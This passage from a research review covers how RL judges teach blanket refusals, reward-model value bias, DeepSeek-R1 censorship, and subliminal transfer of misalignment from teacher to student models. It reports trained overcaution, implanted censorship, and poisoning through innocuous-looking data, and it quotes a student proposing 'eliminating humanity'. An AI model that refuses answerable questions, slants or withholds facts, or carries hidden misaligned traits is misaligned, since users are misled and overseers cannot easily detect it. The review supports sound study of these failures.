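These verdicts affect how a model answers new questions because it can recognise the kind of question. In another test, a grader often rejected correct answers on eight topics, and 77–87% of the effect on training questions carried over to new questions. When the grader instead rejected answers to a random half of the questions on every topic, about 4% carried over, which is within the margin of error of zero.

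The effect extended beyond former states. After training with strict judges, Llama refused to answer 83% of new questions of the form "In what country is X?" that it had reliably answered before. It refused 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

### Why the student goes further than its judge

The trained models also refused to give answers that their judges would have accepted. With the judges at their strictest setting, Llama refused to name 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its judge accepted. But it refused questions about present-day countries less often than its judge rejected correct answers to them. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day countries. After training with that judge, Llama's refusal rates were 89% for former states and 5% for present-day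 countries.

The reward for abstaining helps explain this. With the OLMo judge, a correct answer earns an average of 0.16 on questions about former states and 0.54 on questions about present-day ones, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. A model that treats all questions of one kind alike therefore earns the most by abstaining on every question about former states and answering every question about present-day ones. In this way, the model learns a nearly absolute rule from a difference of degree in the judge's scores.

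This explanation is incomplete. A simple rule based on expected reward did not predict the differences between judges, and rejecting only four of the twelve answers was enough to make Llama refuse most of the category.

### Why accuracy checks and a vote of judges miss the problem

Models trained with strict judges refused about as many questions as models trained with equally strict random rejections, but not the same ones. Per 100 new questions, the judge-trained models refused 25.5 that they had been able to answer, and the others refused 26.6 such questions. Accuracy and the abstention rate therefore looked normal.

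A lost category can also be too small to affect the average much. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew, so refusing all 11 would lower accuracy by 1.5 points. In the experiment with the lenient grader, Llama abstained on 6–8% of test questions whether or not it had lost the category.

A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges rejected many of the same answers. On the same question set, when one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. At the strictest setting, the five-judge vote rejected ten of Llama's twelve former-state answers. Llama then refused to answer 95% of the new former-state capital questions it had known the answers to.

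This happened even though the vote was better than its individual members at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The model still knows the capitals

To test whether Llama had forgotten the capitals, Yue and Vance prevented the Llama model trained with Qwen3.5-9B from writing "I don't know" or anything similar. It then correctly answered 94% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had refused to name, so training had mostly changed its willingness to answer.

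Faulty grading can also damage a model's knowledge. On a different question set, the answer key marked 37–39% of correct answers wrong, across all question types. Four of six Qwen models trained with this key replied "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, they were right on 4% of questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

Yue and Vance did not retrain the models with a better grader, so their experiment doesn't show whether that would stop the refusals the original judge caused. The refusals might be hard to remove with GRPO, because a group in which every rollout is "I don't know" contains no better answer to reinforce. Blocking "I don't know" in some rollouts might solve this by producing answers the grader can reward.

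### How far the findings extend

These results all come from one preprint. The models were small and answers were limited to 32 tokens, so the experiment tested factual recall, not long reasoning. A judge might doubt a whole method of proof the way these judges doubted former-state capitals, but that has not been tested.

Training was also short and strongly penalized drifting from the original model, with a penalty coefficient 200 times the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Without the penalty, models changed 22–94% of their answers to new questions, and Llama's accuracy fell by about half in two runs with a lenient judge. The finding that models keep their knowledge may therefore depend on the penalty.

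Each combination of model and grader had only a few runs, and the results sometimes varied widely. With the actual Qwen3.5-9B judge at the lenient threshold, Llama refused an average of 42% of the former-state capitals it had known, but individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%. Judges' doubts also spread less in smaller models.

### Better-informed graders and the model's own vote

The results for Llama show how the choice of grader affects both wrong answers and refusals:

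| Grader | Wrong answers per 100 new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 11 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, threshold of 0.5 | 18 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, as lenient as the answer key | 6 | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strictest setting | Fewer than 1 | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the reference answer, threshold of 0.5 | 9 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12 | 0% |
| Llama's own vote before training | 7 | 11% |

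Giving the judge a reference answer worked best, but it requires a reference for every training question. Even with references, a very strict threshold isn't safe. When Yue and Vance made this judge accept only 35% of answers, Llama again refused many more questions about the capitals of former states than about those of present-day ones, and the gap was larger than when answers were rejected at random.

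Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed no references as a judge, and in six runs it caused no refusals on capitals the model knew. These results suggest that a stronger judge can teach a model to abstain without the strictest threshold. The researchers did not test Sonnet 5.5 at that threshold, so the results don't show that a stronger judge could use it without causing such refusals.

Developers who have neither reference answers nor a stronger judge can use the model's own answers from before training as labels. The model answers each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agree, that answer is treated as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward. The labels stay fixed, so they cannot deteriorate as they can when a model repeats the vote during training.

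Over six combinations of model and question set, this method scored an average of only 0.2 points below the answer key. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.4 points lower on one set because it was overconfident. On that set, about 29 of its 32 answers had to agree before they were right half the time. Finding a suitable cutoff therefore requires some labelled questions. A stricter cutoff is not always safer, since requiring all 32 answers to agree made Llama refuse to give 59% of the former-state capitals it had known.

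### Judge ensembles for rubric rewards

Liu and colleagues found a more useful way to combine judges than averaging their scores. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rubric scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. On HealthBench, a medical test, the model scored 0.296 when trained with Gemini's scores alone, 0.338 with DeepSeek's alone and 0.307 with the average of the two.

They then removed the influence of answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. For ratings on a scale from 1 to $L$, they measured disagreement as

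$$d=\frac{\max_j r_j-\min_j r_j}{L-1},$$

where $r_j$ is judge $j$'s rating. Ratings of 3 and 8 on a ten-point scale give $d=5/9$, or 0.56. When $d$ was above 0.30, the method replaced the answer's reward with the average of the other answers in the group, so its advantage became zero. This affected about 5% of rollouts and raised the HealthBench score to 0.347.

The researchers also gave more weight to confident judges. If a judge's probabilities over the possible ratings have variance $v$, its weight is $1/(1+v)$. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 has a weight of 1, while a judge split evenly between 2 and 4 has a weight of 0.5. Confidence weighting did not help by itself, but it worked well when combined with dropping disagreements. The best ensemble reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

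The gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was much smaller, from 0.406 to 0.412. The HealthBench result also needs an independent check, because GPT-4o-mini graded the test and was one of the training judges.

Dropping answers on which the judges disagree cannot remove mistakes they share. If both judges wrongly give an answer a low score, $d$ is close to zero and the answer stays in training. In the experiment on capitals, both judges gave low scores to most of the wrongly rejected answers.

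### Training judges to ignore irrelevant cues

Another approach is to reduce the judge's biases before using it. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose between good answers and flawed ones that had misleading advantages, such as citations or extra length. The share of correct verdicts that the model reversed fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without the misleading examples.

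After training, the judge was more accurate on the altered pairs (77.4%) than on the original ones (72.1%). In most of the altered pairs, the worse answer had the cue, so the judge may have learned to treat citations or length as evidence against an answer. A good answer with citations could then get a lower score because of them.

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to multiple-choice questions. They made X correct in half the cases so that the claim would not always point to a wrong answer. RL rewarded correct answers and penalised the model for following the claim to a wrong one.

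Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions with misleading cues from 70.1% to 83.3%. It also made the model more resistant to some cues absent from the training data, such as appeals to authority. The model still had a clear position bias. On validation questions with two options, it was right 88% of the time when the correct option came first and 63% when it came second. Wang and colleagues tested the model's own answers to questions but did not test how using it as a judge would affect another model's training.

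Both methods target cues in the wording or layout. A judge's doubt about former states depends on the subject of the question, so removing a preference for citations or length might not affect that doubt.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proposes a correction that could in principle also apply to subjects. It adjusts a judge's confidence after training so that, within each group of comparisons, the confidence matches how often people agree with the judge. For example, if a judge is 80% confident in answers from its own model family but people prefer them only 60% of the time, the method lowers its confidence. The method requires human preferences for comparison. Its mathematical guarantee is strongest for groups the developer names in advance, and few developers would think to name former states.

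### Checking a judge before training

Yue and Vance recommend a check that could reveal such groups without labelled answers. The developer collects answers that the untrained model gives consistently, has the judge grade them, and counts the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the trained model will probably refuse to answer questions of that kind.

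For Llama, these counts predicted later refusals reasonably well with strict judges, but not at the more lenient threshold. The result also depends on how the developer groups the questions. Strict judges rejected only 18% of Llama's consistent, correct answers about capitals, the lowest share of any topic, because most of the questions were about familiar countries. The researchers saw the problem only when they counted former states separately.

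## Value and political bias in reward models and in DeepSeek-R1

If a judge wrongly rejects the capital of a former state, the mistake can be checked in an atlas. Biases in values are harder to detect, because there is no answer key for whether freedom matters more than love or how a model should describe Taiwan's status. A reward model can inherit these biases by accident from the language model it is based on. Developers can also add them on purpose by training a model to avoid or slant certain subjects.

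### Love and freedom

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on preference data, so its scores should reflect the preferences in that data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores also reflect the original language model.

The team used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question that calls for one word. This shows which tokens score highest and lowest. Earlier work used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one based on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

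The 2026 study covered ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. To compare values and not just single words, the team used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into "agency" (individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and "communion" (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

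On average, communion words made up five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma models and 3.67 for the Llama models. The Llama models' top ten also included an average of 2.33 agency words, but the Gemma models' top ten had none. With a second dictionary, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, though the results for "worst thing" questions were less consistent.

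### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited these leanings, the language models they were built on should have them too. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion words as answers. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so it existed before any preference training.

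They then expressed the difference between two language models as if it were itself a reward model. Suppose RL maximises a reward $r$ while a penalty with coefficient $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point, $\pi_1$. The best possible result is

$$\pi_2(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $Z_x$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

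$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)},$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the question. This formula works for almost any two models, even if neither came from the other. It gives the "implicit reward" that would turn the first model into the second. For example, if Gemma answered "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 50%, the log ratio would be log 5, or 1.61. If the figures for "Love" were 60% and 15%, it would be −1.39.

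The raw ratio has a practical flaw. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion, the log ratio is 13.8, far larger than for "Freedom", although neither model would ever write the token. The team therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability in the first model and $q$ its probability in the second. In the example, "Freedom" now scores 0.48, "Love" −0.52 and the meaningless token about 0.000007. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score identified the change better than the alternatives they tried.

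They then ranked 85,517 tokens by the implicit reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. "Freedom" ranked first, at 0.504, and "Love" ranked second to last, at −0.386, above only a pair of asterisks used for formatting. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally widened with model size.

### How much preference data it takes

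To see whether preference training removes the gap, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with the same data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing.

The team varied the data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs and found that mitigating the difference took about 100,000 or more. The amount of data mattered much more than its source. But a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B preferred communion words even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained between two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a technique that preserves more of the original language model, which may explain why the gap persisted.

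DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs, below the 100,000 mark. That comparison is only suggestive, because Christian and colleagues trained much smaller models and measured just two kinds of value. Larger models might need more data, since the gap between the language models grows with size.

The formula for $\pi_2$ shows how such a bias could reach a model trained with RL. If a reward model scores "Freedom" 0.1 higher than "Love" and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "Freedom" over "Love" by $e$, or about 2.7. The model being trained also starts with its own biases, which the penalty for drifting helps to preserve. A developer who uses Llama for both the model and its reward model could therefore get the same bias from both. Christian and colleagues did not train a language model with the scores, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. One-word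 answers are also very different from the essays and advice that reward models usually grade.

### What DeepSeek-R1 will not discuss

Nobody at Google or Meta appears to have chosen the biases toward love or freedom, but there is good evidence that the bias in DeepSeek-R1's answers about Chinese politics is intentional. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1 as trained under constraints that the Chinese state requires, with further filters in the official app that can interrupt or overwrite an answer. DeepSeek's API also blocks some requests before any answer appears. When researchers submitted 646 politically sensitive topics to it for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), some returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

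Filters of this kind do not affect people who download the model and run it themselves. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions that R1 censors but other models answer, to find out what R1 does without these filters. The comparison with other models matters because many questions about China are also requests for something harmful. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects.

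The team drew 96 categories from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. R1 censored 10,030 of the remaining questions. It skipped its reasoning on all of these, giving a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refusing in the rest.

Because the researchers had selected these questions for being censored, they also wrote 30 new ones for each category. R1 censored every new question in 66 of the 96 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. When the team translated the original 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. It showed no censorship when asked to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects, which suggests that censorship depends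 on the form of the request as well as the subject.

A later audit, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), compared R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about China and 100 about the United States. R1 differed significantly from the others on the questions about China but not on those about the United States. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not differ on either set. The Amazon result is hard to reconcile with evidence that the censorship is in the downloadable model, and the audit does not establish why the two copies differed.

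### How much of it was intended

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that a refusal could be deliberately trained or an unintended generalisation from other training data, and that only the data could show which. R1's stock phrases and missing reasoning make deliberate training the more likely explanation for much of the censorship. However, missing reasoning doesn't cause refusals by itself. When Rager and colleagues made an R1 model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

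Chinese origin alone does not explain the behaviour either. Naseh and colleagues gave the same 10,030 questions to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and found only 13 clear refusals. DeepSeek-V3, which generated and judged some of R1's training data, censored 13.4% of the questions. Some of R1's bias may therefore have come from V3, but R1's much higher rate suggests that something else in its training added to it.

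Deliberate censorship can also spread further than a developer intends. Naseh and colleagues added censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With 30 censored answers, the model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more questions on other Chinese political subjects and more often skipped its reasoning on questions about biology, chemistry and physics.

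Accuracy tests would not have revealed the change. The MATH-500 score was 84.6% without the censored answers and 81.2% with 30 of them, while the score on the science test GPQA Diamond rose from 41.9% to 43.4%. Ten censored answers were enough to produce a censorship rate of 82%, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal sentence.

### Whether R1's students censor too

In tests by Naseh and colleagues, the six models DeepSeek distilled from R1 rarely repeated its censorship. They censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions, mostly ones about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The 800,000 samples used for distillation probably contained very few censored examples, since a small number was enough to change a model in the Taiwan experiment.

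This result suggests that R1's censorship may have come mainly from its base model or its final stage of training. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 and the students on the same 800,000 samples, but R1 started from a different base model, and only R1 had a final stage of RL with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Testing a copy of R1 saved before that stage could distinguish between these explanations.

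Rager and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the largest student, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Their software elicits lists of sensitive topics from a model, has the model write six requests about each topic, and counts the topic as refused if at least half of the requests fail. The student refused to discuss subjects including Taiwan, human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic, but the original Llama model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku discussed them.

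Differences in method may explain part of this conflict. About 90% of the questions in *R1dacted* came from social media, and many were long, while Rager and colleagues used requests written by the model itself and also counted cases where it declined to write them. A third study's results are closer to those of *R1dacted*, though it tested a smaller student. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) gave R1 a political bias score of 0.359 and its student based on Llama 8B a score of 0.246. The student's score was much closer to those of three American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which ranged from 0.208 to 0.238, than to its teacher's.

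### Later versions, and the problem of a neutral answer

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, in September 2025. It reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

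With a larger set of questions that December, CAISI found that R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested, so updating R1 evidently had not removed the behaviour. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, another reasoning model, had a similar score in Chinese. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. It is unclear whether the newest models behave this way, because CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost.

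CAISI is an interested party. Its September announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Its measurements could still be accurate, but another organisation might have tested different narratives or classified some of them differently.

Independent researchers also have to decide what to count as neutral. Naseh and colleagues treated o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased on China, and *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* acknowledges that comparison with Chinese models could have produced different results. Some cases are easy, since a denial of documented deaths at Tiananmen Square is false whatever the reader's politics. Deciding how many sentences on Taiwan's independence should present Beijing's position is much harder. There may be no neutral way to rank agency and communion.

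### Perplexity's attempt to remove the censorship

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1 called R1 1776, after the year of the US Declaration of Independence. The company's experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors and built a multilingual classifier to detect them. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that they ran the classifier on questions from users who had given permission. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, this produced about 40,000 prompts, and Perplexity gathered factual answers to them for training.

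eWeek describes a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial forecast. R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, including possible Chinese export bans.

Human annotators and LLM judges graded the new model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions. Perplexity's documentation, *R1 1776*, describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and says that its reasoning is as good as R1's. Naseh and colleagues independently confirmed part of this claim, finding that R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions when accessed through Perplexity's own service.

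R1 1776's answers were less reliable than Perplexity's description suggests. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of the questions and compared R1 1776's answers with answers they had obtained from the original R1 despite its censorship. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answers more accurate in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. These judgments are subject to the usual weaknesses of language-model judges, but one of R1 1776's answers made a plain factual error by describing the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the Tiananmen protests.

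### Censorship that returned after compression

Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, which Perplexity had made by retraining the corresponding student. The 16-bit original of this model refused none of the Chinese political topics. A version compressed to 8 bits per parameter, as is often done to make models cheaper to run, refused ten groups of topics. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the compressed version skipped its reasoning and gave the same stock refusal as R1.

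Rounding may explain this. Suppose retraining changes a parameter from 0.500 to 0.503, but the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.01. Both values become 0.50, so compression erases the change. Small changes across billions of parameters can alter a model's behaviour, and rounding could undo enough of them to restore the old behaviour.

This is some of the case's clearest evidence that a bias can remain after training appears to have removed it. Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed model but used the compressed one in its commercial service, where users encountered much stronger censorship. A Perplexity engineer confirmed this to Rager and colleagues, and the problem had been fixed by April 8, 2025. They did not test compressed versions of the full-size R1 1776, so it isn't known whether those would behave the same way.

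A model can also stop refusing and still give slanted answers. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from what the Chinese government calls guidance, which shapes the information people receive. They report that guidance remained in the "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's models they tested. The researchers, who work with the China Media Project, also found guidance to some degree in models from all ten companies they tested, including companies that had built on Chinese models. The study, which received funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, is qualitative, so it is better evidence that such answers exist than of how common they are.

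Refusal counts are therefore an incomplete measure of whether retraining a model has worked. A classifier can find refusals and stock phrases fairly easily, but only someone who knows an important fact can notice that an answer leaves it out.

### Social stereotypes in reasoning models

Training for reasoning may also affect biases that nobody set out to change. Researchers often measure social bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about age, nationality, income and similar characteristics. A typical question might mention a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old and ask which one struggles with computers. In some versions of a question, the text gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In others, the text contains the answer, which may or may not fit the stereotype.

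*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares three student models distilled from R1 with ordinary instruction-following models of the same family and size. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary model's result followed by the student's, in per cent. A bias score closer to zero is better.

| Models compared | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias, clear |
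|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92.9 → 84.3 | 3.4 → 6.6 | 83.6 → 86.2 | 10.8 → 5.9 |
| Llama 8B | 80.0 → 78.9 | 7.1 → 7.9 | 87.7 → 90.5 | 5.4 → 7.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.7 → 91.7 | 1.0 → 5.2 | 89.7 → 95.4 | 3.7 → 1.2 |

All three students were less accurate and more biased than the ordinary models on ambiguous questions. On clear questions, all three were more accurate, and the two Qwen students were also less biased. The effect of reasoning training on social bias therefore depends on whether the question contains enough information to answer it.

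*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) partly agrees. Reasoning models were more accurate on clear questions in every category, and their advantage was smaller on ambiguous ones, especially about age, appearance, income and nationality. But it found no reduction in bias to match the gain in accuracy, whereas the two Qwen students' bias on clear questions fell by 45% and 68%. It also found OpenAI's reasoning model o1 more susceptible to bias than GPT-4o, so the pattern may not be specific to DeepSeek's data.

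Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek built the 8B student on the base version of Llama, which lacks the instruction and safety training that the ordinary Llama model had. That missing training, rather than the reasoning examples, could account for some of the extra bias.

The problems used to teach reasoning may also affect bias. R1's first RL stage used only problems with answers that DeepSeek could grade. A model that learns from such problems gets little practice in recognising that a question has no answer, and it may rely on a stereotype when it guesses. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one base model on the same reasoning data, adding some unanswerable questions for only one, and comparing their scores on the ambiguous half of BBQ.

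## Traits that pass from teacher to student through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student model can acquire a trait even from text unrelated to that trait. *Nature* published the study in April 2026. A developer who worries about censorship can search training data for refusals and stock phrases, but removing them may not stop the trait from reaching the student.

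### From number sequences to owls

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI:

1. The researchers instructed one copy of the model to love owls. This copy was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384".
3. The researchers kept only replies in a strict format, which Graphcore's *Subliminal Learning*, a summary of the study, gives as one to ten whole numbers from 0 to 999.
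4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. This copy was the student.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

They did the same with other animals and with trees. Students named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The figure was 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, so training on lists of numbers does not create the preference by itself.

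The team also tried a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers its developers would not want. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still gave more harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one student proposed "eliminating humanity" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

### Correct solutions from a misaligned teacher

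The experiment closest to real reasoning data used chains of thought for mathematics problems instead of lists of random-looking numbers, which nobody uses to train commercial models. Its misaligned teacher had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Cloud and colleagues kept a solution only if its answer was correct and its reasoning showed no sign of misalignment. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these solutions and asked it open-ended questions unrelated to mathematics.

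The student gave harmful answers to some of these questions. Control students, trained on similar data from aligned teachers, did not, as Brodsky also describes in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. The controls practised the same kind of mathematics, so the difference must come from something in the misaligned teacher's solutions that the filter could not detect.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured a similar effect with open models in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). To make a teacher, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. A fresh copy of Llama then learned from this teacher, either on general prompts or on MATH, a set of competition math problems. An LLM judge counted the student's answers as misaligned if they were both harmful and coherent.

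| How the student learned | Misaligned answers after general prompts | Misaligned answers after MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The original Llama gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. Mathematics therefore transmitted much less misalignment than general prompts did, although each pass through the MATH data had more than six times as many examples. But after SFT on the mathematics, the student was still almost four times as likely as the original model to give a misaligned answer. These figures compare the students with the original Llama, but students of an aligned teacher, like those in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, would be a better control.

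The result for on-policy distillation is more surprising because the teacher only grades text that the student writes. In a test with another model, Qwen3-14B, and general prompts, Askin and colleagues used an LLM to discard misaligned rollouts before each update. This removed 15–20% of the text but did not reduce the final rate of misalignment.

The teacher also influenced the student when the text came from the dataset. In one variant, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in MATH's reference solutions. It then gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher had written the solutions. Checking the text more carefully could not have helped much, because the fault was in the probabilities.

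The trait weakened as it passed from teacher to student. With SFT on MATH, the student's rate of misaligned answers was 18.9 percentage points above the original model's, about a quarter of the teacher's increase. If the same fraction passed on again, a third model trained on the student's outputs would give misaligned answers about 11% of the time. This extrapolates from one generation, but it suggests that a hidden trait will usually fade along a chain of models unless something else reinforces it.

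### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, a small enough imitation step cannot move the student away from the teacher. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $f(\theta)$ the model's outputs on the training prompts.

1. Acquiring the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount $d$.
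2. This changes its outputs on the training prompts by about $Jd$. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes.
3. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and tries to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, $\tfrac12\lVert f(\theta)-f(\theta_0+d)\rVert^2$. The gradient of this loss at the start is $-J^\top Jd$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student by

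$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d.$$

4. The inner product of this step with $d$ is positive if the student moves towards the teacher and negative if it moves away:

$$d^\top\Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length is never negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on these prompts. Otherwise the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about.

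Suppose a toy model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its output on number prompts is $a+b$, and its score for "owl" is $b$. The teacher's $b$ goes up by 1, which raises both the output and the score by 1. The student imitates only the number output. Gradient descent raises $a$ and $b$ equally, so the student matches the teacher's number output after each has risen by 0.5. Its owl score has also risen by 0.5, although nothing in training mentioned owls.

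Now suppose the student is a different model whose number output is $a-b$. To raise that output by 1, gradient descent raises $a$ by 0.5 and lowers $b$ by 0.5, so the owl score falls. The proof requires a shared starting point because it uses the same $J$ for teacher and student.

The theorem covers one small step and a student that matches the teacher's outputs directly. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and usually uses only the tokens the teacher generated. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect, so it can't predict whether a student will name owls 13% of the time or 60%.

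The teacher and student may not need a shared start either. Cloud and colleagues showed that a small image network could learn to classify handwritten digits from its teacher's outputs without training on any digit images or on the outputs that name the digits. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, obtained transfer in a similar setting even after they randomised the student's hidden layers or changed its architecture. They conclude that transfer depends on compatible output layers. Language models may behave differently from these small image networks.

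### Which parts of the text matter

Teachers with different traits would write the same next token at most points in a list of numbers. Researchers call the few tokens on which they would differ divergence tokens. Schrodi and colleagues found that training only on divergence tokens preserves the transfer, while leaving them out weakens it, according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). That paper measured how much each token's probability depended on the trait. On average, the five most affected tokens in a sequence accounted for 67% of the total difference for the owl trait and 71% for the malicious-response trait.

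A small difference in wording can also add up over a large dataset. Suppose an aligned model starts the last line of a solution with "So" 50% of the time and a misaligned one 52% of the time. A single solution would not reveal which model wrote it, but over 10,000 solutions the misaligned model would write "So" about 200 more times, four times the typical random variation. Lecture notes from MIT explain subliminal learning as the combined effect of many such weak correlations, which strengthen a tendency the model already had.

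Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, produced such an effect without a teacher. They calculated which numbers in random lists would push a model towards naming elephants as its favourite animal and which would push it away. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but ignored some of the numbers that pushed it away, and its stated favourite shifted. The useful numbers varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed and data order. The note is preliminary, but it helps explain why people who read the lists find nothing suspicious.

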